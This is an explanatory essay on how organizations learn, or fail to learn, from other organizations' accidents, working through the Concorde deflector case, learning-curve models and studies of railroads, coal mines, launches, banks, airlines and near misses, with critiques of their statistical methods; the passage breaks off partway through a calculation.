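# How organizations learn, or fail to learn, from other organizations' accidents

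## What counts as learning from another organization's accident

Organizations that run dangerous operations, such as airlines, railways, mines and hospitals, can lower their risk by studying other organizations' accidents, without having those accidents themselves. An organization learns vicariously when another organization's experience causes it to change in a way that lowers its own risk. Research on this grew out of older work on how factories become cheaper to run with practice, and much of it uses accident records to measure how far one firm's accident rate depends on what has happened to other firms. The same question applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

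### The Concorde deflector

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of accidents at American airlines, uses the Air France Concorde crash of July 2000 to show that airlines under the same rules take different things from experience. It reports that investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The example can easily give the impression that Air France lost an aircraft because it ignored its rival's warning.

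The French investigation supports the first half of that but not the second. BEA, the French state bureau that investigates air accidents, traces the deflector's history in *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse (95)* (2022). The part sits in front of each main landing gear and keeps spray out of the engine intakes. It weighs about four kilograms and is made mostly of composite material and glass fibre so that it breaks easily. In October 1993 a tyre burst on a British Airways Concorde taxiing at Heathrow and damaged the deflector, and a piece of the deflector probably punctured a fuel tank. In January 1995 an optional service bulletin, a notice that proposes a modification to operators, suggested running two cables through the deflector's leading edge to hold the pieces if it broke. British Airways fitted modified deflectors. Air France did not apply the bulletin, and BEA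 does not say why.

The crash began with a strip of metal about 43 centimetres long, which had fallen from a Continental Airlines DC-10 five minutes earlier. The strip cut one of the Concorde's tyres during the take-off run. A 4.5-kilogram piece of tyre struck the underside of the wing, sending a shock through a full fuel tank that pushed out a panel of the tank's skin from the inside. Fuel poured out at about 60 kilograms a second and caught fire. Two engines lost thrust, and the aircraft crashed less than ninety seconds after the tyre failed.

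BEA did not list the deflector among the probable causes, but investigators also found a small hole in the same tank, made by an unidentified object that may have come from the landing gear area. BEA concluded that this puncture could not by itself have thrown out the panel, though it did not rule out the combined effect of several impacts. The British investigators, in comments appended to the report, declined to rank the two mechanisms. Learmount's *AAIB disputes procedures in French crash investigation* reports that both sides nevertheless agreed on the fundamental causes. A piece of the deflector could conceivably have played a part, but no evidence shows that it did. When the aviation authorities set the conditions for Concorde's return to service, they changed the deflector's shape and had its retaining cable removed, which would be odd if a missing cable had caused the crash. Air France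 did not apply a lesson from a rival's experience, but this probably did not cause the crash.

### Terms

An accident is an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which supplied Haunschild and Sullivan's data, defines it in nearly the same words. An incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have. For AI developers, "incident" has a broader meaning and covers any reported safety event, whether or not it caused harm. A near miss is an incident that would have become an accident if luck or a last barrier had not prevented it. The Heathrow puncture of 1993 was arguably a near miss, because a fuel tank had a hole in it but nothing caught fire.

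A latent condition is a weakness in design, management or culture that goes unnoticed until it combines with other causes. Concorde's certification rules, for example, required a tyre to withstand four times its normal pressure but, as BEA points out, did not require any study of how a burst tyre would break up or how heavy the pieces would be.

An organization's own experience includes its accidents, incidents and uneventful operations. A third party is a body outside the operating firms, such as BEA or an aviation authority, that draws or enforces lessons. A common cause is a shared source, such as a supplier, that produces similar accidents at several firms. Air France and British Airways flew the same aircraft from the same manufacturers, so similar tyre bursts at both airlines would suggest a problem with the shared design more than a failure to learn.

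### Four things that resemble it

Copying comes closest to vicarious learning. An airline might fit retaining cables because its rival has them, and this might reduce its risk even if it doesn't know what they are for. But it is responding to the rival's practice rather than the rival's experience, and it will copy a useless practice as readily as a good one. It also can't tell when the practice is no longer needed. After the deflector's shape changed, only someone who knew why the cable was there could judge whether to keep it.

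A firm that watches a rival pay fines or face prosecution may also become more careful, though it has learned only how firms are punished when caught. The change counts as learning rather than deterrence if the firm would have made it even if the rival had gone unpunished. Pursuing punishment can also make an accident harder to explain. BEA, the French air accident investigator, states that its only aim is to draw lessons and that it does not apportion blame, but French magistrates ran a separate inquiry alongside its investigation. The British investigators complained that the judicial authorities had withheld photographs of the runway for six weeks.

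Regulators can produce the same change in every firm by ordering it. In June 1979 an Air France Concorde burst a tyre while taking off from Washington, and the debris punctured three fuel tanks. After a study by the manufacturer, binding orders in 1981 and 1982 required a system to detect under-inflated tyres, an inspection before each take-off, and stronger wheels and tyres. British Airways had to make these changes even if nobody there had considered the Washington accident. A third party had learned from the event, and the change at British Airways would probably not have outlived the order if its engineers had seen no point in it. When a 1995 bulletin made a change optional, the two airlines responded differently.

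Finally, engines and instruments improve for everyone, so accident rates fall even when no firm studies another's accidents. Shared technology and rules don't fully explain accident rates, however, because firms that have both still have different rates. Haunschild and Sullivan report that American Airlines averaged 10.3 accidents per million departures from 1957 to 1986, while US Air averaged 6.6. Fleet age, training or management may explain some of that gap, so it is a reason to look for differences in learning but doesn't prove that they exist.

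### Five steps

Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, define learning from failure as a process in which people identify a failure, analyse its causes, then search for and implement a solution. When the failure belongs to another organization, they must also judge that it concerns them and remember it, perhaps through many years without such an accident of their own. The five steps are therefore noticing the event, judging it relevant, explaining it, acting on it and remembering it.

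Take the Heathrow puncture again, and imagine a second airline with the same aircraft.

- **Notice.** Its engineers may never hear of the event. When BEA searched for earlier tyre and landing gear events on Concorde, it found 21 that only one source had reported and for which no detailed information existed.
- **Judge relevant.** They may hear of it and set it aside, because a jammed brake burst the tyre and their own brakes have given no trouble. The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods call this distancing through differencing: dismissing another's accident by pointing to differences between its circumstances and one's own.
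- **Explain.** They may take it seriously but see only a brake fault, change how they maintain the brakes and leave the deflector alone.
- **Act.** They may understand it perfectly and leave an optional bulletin on the shelf.
- **Remember.** They may fit the cables, and ten years later a mechanic who has never heard of Heathrow leaves them off after an overhaul.

Whichever step failed, the next burst tyre breaks a deflector and a loose piece punctures a tank. A repeated accident therefore shows that a firm did not learn, but reveals very little about why. For Air France, the record shows only that the lesson got no further than the fourth step. Air France may not have seen the lesson as relevant, because every tank puncture on a Concorde after 1979 happened to a British Airways aircraft, and its own record gave it little cause to worry about deflectors. This is a guess, and cost or simple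 delay would fit the facts as well.

The last step, building the lesson into a firm's equipment or routines, is easy to overlook. Dahlin and colleagues warn that without it, failure rates can rise again.

### The learning curve

Researchers who study many firms at once rarely see these steps. They see counts of accidents, and their main tool is the learning curve. It comes from manufacturing, where the logarithm of the cost per unit tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of cumulative output rises. For accidents, and with a firm's own experience only, the equation is:

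ln R = a − b ln E

R is the firm's accident rate, for instance accidents per 100,000 departures. E is its cumulative experience, which a researcher may count in flights or in past accidents. The coefficient a is the starting level, given as the logarithm of the rate when E equals one. The coefficient b is the speed of improvement, and one percent more experience goes with a rate about b percent lower. If b is 0.3, each doubling of experience multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a fall of 19 percent. Another 19 percent fall requires another doubling, so a firm gains most from its early experience.

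The learning curve describes an improvement without explaining it. Concorde had 13 tyre events on take-off in its first 24,052 flights, up to 1981, then 8 in the next 42,628, up to 1994, and 1 in the 17,261 after that. The rate fell from 5.4 per 10,000 flights to 0.6. A learning curve fitted to these numbers would be steep. BEA cautions that the events are few, but it credits the improvement to the measures taken, several of which were compulsory. The coefficient b would therefore combine the effects of the regulator's orders with those of anything the airlines had worked out for themselves.

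To look for vicarious learning, researchers add a term for everybody else:

ln R = a − b ln E − c ln O

O is the cumulative experience of the other firms, and c is its coefficient. If the firm's own experience stays fixed, a one percent increase in O is associated with a rate about c percent lower. If c is zero, the firm's rate is unrelated to the other firms' experience, and if c is negative, the rate rises as their experience grows.

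Even when c is large, a firm can learn less from one accident at a rival than from one of its own. The rivals' experience matters because they have had so many accidents. If a firm has had 10 accidents and its rivals 200, with b at 0.2 and c at 0.4, one more accident of its own adds ten percent to E and lowers its accident rate by about 1.9 percent. One more at a rival adds half a percent to O and lowers the firm's rate by about 0.2 percent.

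The bigger difficulty is that O grows every year for every firm, and so do technical knowledge and regulation. Unless the researcher includes separate terms for these, c will include their effects. A common cause can also distort c, because one supplier's bad part can raise accidents at several firms at once and hide whatever they learned from one another.

The two coefficients may also reflect different kinds of learning. Dahlin and colleagues distinguish learning by doing, which is mostly automatic and tacit, from analytical learning, in which people use information about a past event to redesign a routine. A firm can learn in both ways from its own operations, but it can hardly learn by doing from a distant accident. Any real learning reflected in c should therefore be mostly analytical, which is the kind that needs all five steps.

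### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues reviewed studies of individuals, groups and organizations and sorted the conditions for learning into three groups. One of these, opportunity, means having information about failures and enough time to think about it. Researchers have studied opportunity in whole organizations more than the other two conditions, probably because they can count accidents. E and O in the equation above both measure opportunity. Near misses add to opportunity only if somebody records them.

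Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to preventing failures. It depends partly on the organization's aspiration level, which is the performance it expects of itself based on its own past and its peers. The theory is that managers look for solutions when results fall below that level and leave things alone when results are above it. A culture of blame weakens motivation. In hospitals, staff often keep quiet about errors because they do not trust managers to look for the true causes.

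Ability is the skill to find the right cause and change what the organization does. Researchers seldom measure it directly in whole organizations. They compare organizations with similar experience and attribute the remaining differences in learning to ability. This inference is weak because those differences also reflect everything else the researchers didn't measure. Dahlin and colleagues add that low ability and low motivation are hard to tell apart from outside. A firm that tolerates frequent errors may be overwhelmed by them or may not care.

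It is also unclear how the three combine. Some theorists expect them to multiply, so that a firm lacking any one of them would learn nothing, however much it had of the other two. Most studies in the review examined only one or two of them.

All three depend on people being able to interpret the evidence, and outcomes can mislead them. A faulty process can end well, which Dahlin and colleagues call a spurious success, and a sound process can end badly, which they call a spurious failure. They suggest that these misleading outcomes help explain why some fields improve much faster than others. By the figures they cite, the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70 percent, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350 percent. Part of the hospital increase comes from new definitions and better counting, but they still find little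 or no improvement in hospitals.

Concorde's record before its crash in July 2000 included spurious successes. BEA lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. Six led to punctured tanks, and none caused a fire. After the Washington incident, engineers considered protecting the underside of the wings but decided from test results that this was unnecessary. Nobody reopened the question, because later incidents revealed no particular weakness in the structure. The fuel tanks got flexible linings only after the crash. BEA nevertheless holds that even a deep analysis of every earlier event could not have predicted the accident, because nobody had seen a civil aircraft's tank rupture in that way before. If BEA is right, even an airline with the opportunity, motivation and engineering skill to learn from those events would not have foreseen the accident.

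## Measured effects in railways, coal mines, rocket launches and banks

A single case such as the Concorde deflector rarely shows whether one firm's experience made another safer, so researchers have looked for an average effect across many firms and years. Four of the main studies cover American freight railroads, coal mines and banks, and rocket launches around the world. They estimate versions of the coefficient c, which links a firm's risk to other firms' experience. The railroad, mine and bank studies all conclude that other organizations' failures reduce a firm's risk. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the usual methods can find learning in data that contain none.

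### Freight railroads

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied America's Class 1 freight railroads, the largest by revenue, from 1975 to 2001. The outcome they measured was accident cost per mile operated. For each railroad, they also measured its past operations and accidents, and those of all the other railroads.

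They wanted to know whether a railroad's learning depends on how it is doing compared with its aspiration level, which comes from its own past and its peers. Studies of this kind usually calculate the level as a weighted average:

A = wP + (1 − w)H

P is the peers' average performance, H is the firm's own past performance with recent years counting most, and w is the weight on the peers. Suppose a railroad has averaged 4 accidents per million train miles, its peers average 3, and the two count equally, so its aspiration level is 3.5. A year with 3.6 accidents per million train miles is close to what its managers expect, while a year with 6 is much worse.

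Railroads close to their aspiration level gained most from their own operations and accidents. The further a railroad was from that level, the less it gained from its own experience and the more from other railroads'. If d is the distance, the finding amounts to:

b = b₀ − b₁d and c = c₀ + c₁d

with b₁ and c₁ both positive. Baum and Dahlin explain this with an older theory of how firms search for solutions. Managers who get roughly the results they expected keep their routines and refine them, and the firm's own accidents are the best guide to what needs refining. Managers who get very different results begin to doubt the routines themselves. Their own accidents all come from a system they no longer trust, so they look at how other railroads work.

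Baum and Dahlin state the result for any deviation from the aspiration level, good or bad. In their review, Dahlin and colleagues describe it only for railroads doing worse than their peers. The difference matters because a railroad with an unusually good record has no obvious problem to solve. It may still look outside the company because it has money and time to spare for experiments. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009) discuss this behaviour in banks in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* and call it slack search.

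The most serious weakness is regression to the mean. A more ordinary year usually follows an unusually bad one, whether or not anyone has learned anything. A railroad with far more accidents than its peers will therefore tend to drift back toward them. Since the peers' record is part of the aspiration level, the drift can look as though the railroad had learned from its peers. Using accident cost as the measure makes this worse because it fluctuates so much, as one derailed train of chemicals can cost more than a year of minor collisions. A researcher can include d as a separate term to account for the drift, but any drift it misses may end up in b₁ and c₁.

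### Coal mines

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used federal records on American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 to estimate how earlier accidents change a mine's chance of a fatal one. The sample contains 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. Madsen calls these accidents disasters, although the federal mine regulator reserves that word for accidents with at least five deaths. BYU, the university where Madsen worked, reports these effects:

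| Earlier event | Mine's risk of a fatal accident | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | about 85 percent lower | two years, then fading, gone after about five |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | 2.5 to 3 percent lower | still present after two years, stronger after three or four, then fading |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 percent lower | one year |

If the effects multiply, a mine would need about 26 minor accidents in a year to get as much protection as it gets from one fatal accident. Madsen concludes that mines learn from fatal and minor accidents through different mechanisms.

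The data could not establish what those mechanisms are. A typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, and Madsen thought that the people who work there forget how dangerous mining is, and that a death elsewhere reminds them to pay attention to the safety procedures they already have. If this is right, mines judge the accident relevant and act on it without needing to explain it. Because the reminder works through motivation and requires no analysis, a mine could respond this way even to an accident whose causes had nothing to do with its own hazards.

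Madsen compared mines, and a company may own several. Some of the effect of other mines' accidents could therefore come from learning within a company rather than vicarious learning.

### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied orbital launches worldwide, where failures are hard to hide. The data cover 1957 to 2004, according to the study's library record. They examined whether each launch failed, and measured experience mainly by running totals of past successes and past failures. Launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes and kept that knowledge longer, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

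A plausible reason is that failures attract far more study than successes. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, reports that after NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. Successful launches don't receive that kind of scrutiny. However, the finding compares failures with successes, so it is only indirect evidence of how much an organization learns from its rivals.

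The measured effect may also be a product of the method. Bennett and Snyder, in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the usual equation on simulated data. They generated 1,000 events, each with a one percent chance of failure, so that experience made no difference. In one series, which happened to contain six failures, the equation indicated that each past failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points. The result was statistically significant, even though a one percent chance cannot fall by 3.1 points. Across 1,000 random series, they got false positives about half the time or more, compared with about five percent of the time for a sound test.

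Part of the trouble comes from how the totals grow. After a launch company's first failure, its count of failures stays at one while its count of successes climbs with each successful launch. The next failure ends that run, so it comes when the count of successes is at its highest. The same thing happens between later failures, so within each run, more past successes go with a higher risk. The equation fits this with a positive coefficient on successes. It also has a negative coefficient on failures, because otherwise the predicted risk would rise through the whole record. As a result, past failures appear to reduce risk and past successes appear to increase it.

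Running totals also never shrink, so a chance failure stays in the count permanently. Ordinary significance tests are designed for data in which the effect of a chance event fades. When the effect doesn't fade, the tests produce significant results too often, which econometricians call the unit root problem.

Random data thus yield the same pattern that Madsen and Desai found, with organizations appearing to learn more from failures than from successes. Bennett and Snyder list the launch study, the railroad study and Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study among those with equations of this type. They do not claim to have refuted any of them, because each departs from the standard equation in ways that may weaken the problem. The way the totals grow should also distort c less than it distorts b, since a firm's own failure does not change the count of its rivals' failures. But rivals' experience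 is also a running total, so the unit root problem still applies.

They propose counting only the failures in a short recent window, such as the last five events. In simulated data where each recent failure lowered the risk by one percentage point, this method recovered the right figure. They then applied it to 111,719 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. Under the usual equation, transplant centres appeared to learn strongly from past deaths, though the effect was only about half as large as in random data. Under the new method, there was no sign of learning. If the previous patient at a centre had died within a day, the next patient's risk of doing so was 0.74 percentage points higher, from a base of a little over one percent.

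However, this is a test of very fast learning, because transplants at the same centre were on average about nine days apart. A hospital that spent six months redesigning its procedures after a death would appear to have learned nothing. The mines in Madsen's study took years to show their full response to accidents elsewhere.

### Banks

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, asked whether American commercial banks survive longer when other institutions have failed or nearly failed. They counted both troubled banks and troubled thrifts (savings institutions that mostly lend for homes), and separated local cases from distant ones. Local cases improved a bank's chances of survival more than distant ones, whether they involved banks or thrifts.

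Banks also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures. According to Dahlin and colleagues, Kim and Miner used banks' ratings to identify near-failures, which are more serious than near misses because the bank was close to collapse before it recovered. Drawing on comments from people in the industry, Kim and Miner suggest that competitors forget a failed bank once it disappears, while the managers of a bank that recovers can describe both what went wrong and what they did about it.

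Survival is hard to interpret because a bank can benefit from a neighbour's failure by taking over its customers, without learning anything. This would help nearby banks most, which is also what Kim and Miner found. Competition less easily explains why near-failures helped more than failures, since a bank that recovers keeps its customers, so the near-failure result is better evidence of learning. But a recovering local economy could also explain that result, because it would help both the troubled bank and the other banks in town.

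### Other reasons why risk might fall

The spread of safer technology is the hardest of these to rule out. Accidents were declining in several of these industries long before the studies began. CDC's *Underground Coal Mining Disasters and Fatalities*, an account by the US public health agency, puts the peak of American mining disasters at 20 in 1909, with a decline from then until 2006.The obvious way to keep this decline out of c is to allow each year its own general level of risk, but this also removes most of the evidence for vicarious learning. Suppose, for simplicity, that experience has a linear effect and that researchers count everybody's experience from the same date. The industry's total experience T is then the same for every firm in a given year, and the others' experience is O = T − E. The accident rate becomes:

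R = a − bE − cO = (a − cT) − (b − c)E

Since T changes only from year to year, the separate yearly levels absorb cT along with the effects of technology. A researcher can then estimate only b − c, the difference between the effects of a firm's own experience and that of others. This could show that a firm's own experience matters more, but not whether others' experience matters at all. Taking logarithms makes it possible to separate b from c, but only by relying on the exact shape of the learning curve.

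Researchers get stronger evidence by comparing firms that should respond differently to the same accident. New signalling equipment might help all railroads, but it would not obviously make those far from their aspiration levels depend more on others' accidents. Better banking software should not make local failures more useful to other banks than distant ones. The comparisons by Baum and Dahlin and by Kim and Miner are therefore more persuasive than a national average, although regression to the mean and local business conditions could produce similar patterns.

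New rules take time, so the effects of regulation after an accident tend to appear later than those of an organization's own response. The effect Madsen found at other mines strengthens after three or four years, which BYU attributes to heightened regulation. The earlier effect could be the mines' own response. But inspectors can also become stricter within weeks of an accident, before any rule changes, so the timing does not clearly separate the effect of regulation from that of the mines' own response.

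*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, gives more reason to suspect outside pressure. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state were 18 to 80 percent lower, and productivity was 11 percent lower. There was also some evidence that mines employed more managers. The lost productivity cost about two and a half times as much as the safety gains were worth. If the mines had discovered a better way to work, they would probably not have lost so much. They seem instead to have accepted lower productivity in return for more safety while regulators were watching closely, or while they feared the consequences of another accident. Mines that found this expensive would have a reason to relax later, which may partly explain why the effects Madsen measured fade.

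Regression to the mean is less of a problem for Madsen's estimate of the effect of other mines' accidents than for the estimate of the effect of a mine's own. If a mine has exactly one fatal accident in 24 years, and a researcher compares the years after it with that mine's average, the later years will look safer whether or not the mine learned anything. But that illusion would last until the end of the records, and Madsen found that the effect disappeared after about five years. One mine's record would not return to normal after a death at another unless something temporary had raised the risk at both. For example, if a coal boom led mines everywhere to rush production, their records would improve when it ended, and they would appear to have learned from each other.

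Changes in reporting affect counts of minor accidents far more than counts of rocket failures or mine deaths, which are hard to conceal. Minor accidents are easy to leave out of the record, so a firm that takes safety more seriously may report more of them and appear to get worse. Federal reporting rules for railroads changed in January 1975, which made earlier and later counts impossible to compare, but Baum and Dahlin's starting date avoids that break. The damage threshold for reporting has risen since, but this affects total costs less than it would affect a count of accidents, because the accidents that drop out are the least expensive.

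Firms that disappear also complicate the measurements. A mine that closes after a fatal accident cannot have another, so a careless count would treat it as having a good safety record. When one railroad merges with another, the other company's accidents become part of its own experience. How researchers count such cases can change the results substantially. Kim and colleagues followed 2,696 banks that opened between 1984 and 1998, of which 259 failed and 905 left the sample through mergers or acquisitions that were not failures. The failure rate is 14.5 percent if the 905 are left out and 9.6 percent if they are counted as survivors.

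Kim and colleagues used survival analysis, which counts each bank only for as long as it existed. They classed a merger as a failure if the government's deposit insurer had to support it financially. Survival analysis works well here if the other merged banks were about as healthy as those that stayed independent. If many of them sold themselves because they expected trouble, the method will miss failures that the mergers prevented.

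The same study also found that banks that had recovered from serious trouble of their own were more likely to survive only after they had done so enough times. With little such experience, their risk of failure rose. Kim and colleagues argue that after one escape, managers credit whatever they happened to do at the time and repeat it in situations it does not fit. A straight learning curve would miss this pattern because it assumes that each additional experience helps.

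### How large the effect is

The coal mines offer the clearest comparison between the effects of a mine's own accidents and those of others. A fatal accident lowers risk about thirty times as much at the mine where it happens as at any other mine. But the 938 fatal accidents in the sample come to only about 39 a year nationwide, or one per mine every 250 years. Without any learning, a mine that has just had a fatal accident would average 0.008 more over the next two years, so an 85 percent reduction prevents about 0.007. All the other mines together would have about 39 in a single year, so a reduction of 2.5 to 3 percent prevents about one. On these figures, nearly all the safety benefit of a fatal accident goes to mines where it did not happen.

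The estimated reductions in risk at other mines are probably too large, though. If every fatal accident lowered the risk elsewhere by 2.5 to 3 percent for four years, and the effects multiplied, the risk would fall to one or two percent of what it would otherwise have been. Without vicarious learning, American coal mines would then have had at least two thousand fatal accidents a year, which is hard to believe. The effects most likely overlap, since a mine has little left to learn from the tenth roof collapse in a year. Regulation or the long decline in accidents may also account for some of the estimated effect.

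In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) re-examined the same railroads over the same years and found that they learned more from others' accidents than from their own, much of it through third parties. This result may be compatible with the coal mine findings, though they seem to contradict each other, because Madsen's figures compare accidents one for one, while a learning curve compares equal percentage increases in experience.

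There is a wider disagreement between the statistical studies and researchers who observe organizations firsthand. Bennett and Snyder cite the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who thinks few organizations learn from failure. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of the failures in their organizations were truly blameworthy, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. People then keep failures to themselves, and the lessons are lost. Faulty statistics may explain some of the disagreement. Madsen's idea of a wake-up call suggests another explanation. A mine where everyone is more careful for a few years after a death elsewhere will have fewer accidents, but an observer looking for new procedures there may find none.

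## Which accidents teach, and how long the lesson lasts

On a learning curve, two accidents add the same amount to a firm's experience whether or not they had the same cause. Haunschild and Sullivan suspected that the mix of causes also matters. They studied federal records of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, counting both as events. Each observation was a firm-year, meaning one airline in one year. They set aside 929 of the 2,710 firm-years because the airline had had no event in the previous three years and so had no causes to compare. The other 1,781 averaged 4.07 events per 100,000 departures.

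Rates varied widely around that average. The largest carriers had 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, and the medium-sized regional carriers had 8.78. The highest rate in the data was roughly 118, or about one event in 850 departures.

### Variety of causes

Two readers sorted the causes of every event into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error, turbulence and birds. A Southwest accident in 1997 had six causes, from birds in an engine to the airline's failure to train its crews together. A Delta accident in 1995 had only one: a flight attendant had not sat down before severe turbulence. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes with a standard formula for diversity:

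V = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with a single cause scores zero. An event with two mechanical faults and a pilot's mistake scores 0.64. An event with a mechanical fault, a maintenance mistake and a pilot's mistake scores 1.10, the maximum for three causes.

They used the formula to measure variety both within and across events. Variety within events is the average score of an airline's individual events. For variety across events, they pooled the causes of all the airline's events in a year and scored them as if they belonged to one event. An airline that has four events in a year, each with a different single cause, scores zero within events and 1.39 across them. Both measures cover the previous three years, with the most recent year counted in full, the year before it at two thirds and the earliest at one third.

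Airlines with more variety had fewer events afterwards. One standard deviation more variety within events was associated with about 0.88 fewer later events per 100,000 departures, which is 22 percent of the average of 4.07. One standard deviation more variety across events was associated with about 1.66 fewer, or 41 percent of the average.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how different accidents might teach more than similar ones. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, a maintenance crew fixed a warning light but forgot to put the engines' drive covers back, and both engines lost their oil in flight. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline could have blamed its pilots and stopped there. Because the mistakes were so different, managers looked for what they had in common and found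 that the company was pressing everyone to get flights out on time. Neither accident alone would easily have revealed that pressure, which was a latent condition.

The kinds of error that declined fit this explanation fairly well. Airlines with more varied histories later had fewer errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and mechanics, and fewer failures of supervision. They did not have fewer errors by air traffic controllers or passengers, or fewer equipment faults. If the apparent benefit of variety were a statistical quirk, errors outside the airline's control would probably have declined too. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that investigators may instead have become less inclined to blame pilots.

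The larger figure, for variety across events, is less certain. An airline needs several events to have much variety across them, so the number of events and the variety across them are closely correlated, at 0.82. Once the equation includes variety across events, the number of an airline's past events no longer has a significant effect. Some of the benefit credited to variety could therefore come from having more events to learn from. This is less of a problem for variety within events, because a single event can have many causes.

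Having more errors of one type did not generally lead the airlines to have fewer of that type later. Repetition did help when the events had a single cause.

Simple explanations can also do harm. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of American natural gas pipelines from 2002 to 2012, found that after failures caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The proposed reason is that managers have limited attention and human error takes a disproportionate share of it. Failures with other causes attracted less attention and led to weaker learning. A company that retrains its staff after a mistake may therefore neglect its corroding pipes even as its record on human error improves.

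### Uniform and mixed fleets

Haunschild and Sullivan then split the airlines at the median by how mixed their fleets were. They measured this by applying the same formula to aircraft types, so an airline with only one type, such as Southwest, scores zero. Airlines in the uniform half had fewer events when their own history was more varied. Those in the mixed half showed no such benefit, but their event rate fell as the whole industry accumulated experience, which did not happen in the uniform half.

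They suggest that a mixed-fleet airline struggles to learn from its own complicated accidents because it is a complicated organization, already overloaded with information, where one department may not know what another has found out. But it is more likely to have specialists who analyse the industry's data, so it can learn from other airlines.

If so, this is vicarious learning by some of the world's largest airlines. But "industry experience" here means the total miles that all American airlines had flown, apparently counted from 1983. A running total only rises, so it also reflects other things that changed over the same years. Haunschild and Sullivan concede that it captures technology and regulation, and they give the example of better weather technology, which had made turbulence much more predictable.

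The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. In the stricter version of the analysis, which compares each airline only with itself over time, a doubling of industry miles would prevent about 5.2 events per 100,000 departures, but the mixed-fleet airlines averaged only 2.8. That version also includes each airline's age, which rises by one every year. Industry miles follow the same trend over time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

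Better technology was available to every airline, yet only those with mixed fleets improved, which supports Haunschild and Sullivan's reading. But new technology often arrives in new aircraft, and an airline has a mixed fleet while it replaces an old type with a new one. A mixed fleet may therefore be partly a sign that an airline was modernizing. Regulators may also have pressed mixed-fleet airlines harder, as Haunschild and Sullivan suggest.

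Fleet mix may not be what determines whether an airline benefits from variety in its own events. In other splits of the sample, variety helped every group except the twelve largest carriers, which differ from the rest in many ways besides their aircraft. The estimated effect in the mixed-fleet half is also so imprecise that it could be as large as in the uniform-fleet half, although a separate test on the whole sample did find a difference. So the study gives reasonable evidence that most airlines learned from the variety of their own events, and weak evidence that mixed-fleet airlines learned from other airlines' events.

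The results for severity are just as uneven. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, write that earlier studies show more learning after more severe failures, citing research on airlines by Haunschild and Sullivan. *Learning from Complexity* found this only for airlines with uniform fleets. Across its whole sample, each extra point on a four-point severity scale went with about 2.2 more later events per 100,000 departures. Severe accidents probably happen more often at airlines that are already dangerous, which would hide any learning from them. The coal mines are better evidence that severity matters, because a fatal accident there had a far larger effect than a minor one.

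### Near misses

An organization that could learn from near misses would not have to wait for accidents, and it would have plenty to study. The management scholar Peter Madsen, quoted by Newswise, says that at least one potentially hazardous error occurs on 68 percent of commercial flights. Very few of these errors lead to an accident, so people often conclude that the errors are safe.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. An organization that judges its managers this way has little reason to ask what went wrong in a near miss.

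Further experiments tested how near misses affect later decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data about failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. In another, students playing for payoffs made daily decisions about operating a vehicle, given estimates of the damage to its wheels. People who knew about near misses were more willing to choose the riskier option because the risk felt lower to them.

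Expertise does not seem to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. In a study of floods and hurricanes reported by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after one.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger afterwards and take more risks. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a resilient near miss. In a vulnerable near miss, people see a disaster that almost happened, usually because something draws their attention to the harm it could have done. The same facts can be interpreted either way. An engineer could describe Concorde's six tank punctures without a fire as six times the design withstood the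 damage or six times there happened to be no spark.

Better descriptions have a limited effect, though. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) points out that in this research, people who heard about a vulnerable near miss were about as likely to take precautions as people who heard about no near miss. Stressing how close the disaster came removed the false reassurance but did not make people more careful.

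Sandman also argues that feeling reassured by a near miss can be rational. To a safety professional who already knows how often a dangerous situation leads to an accident, a near miss is bad news because it shows only that the situation has arisen again. For someone who does not know the odds, the harmless outcome is also evidence that an accident is unlikely.

A small calculation shows how far this argument goes. The expected number of accidents in a year is:

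A = nq

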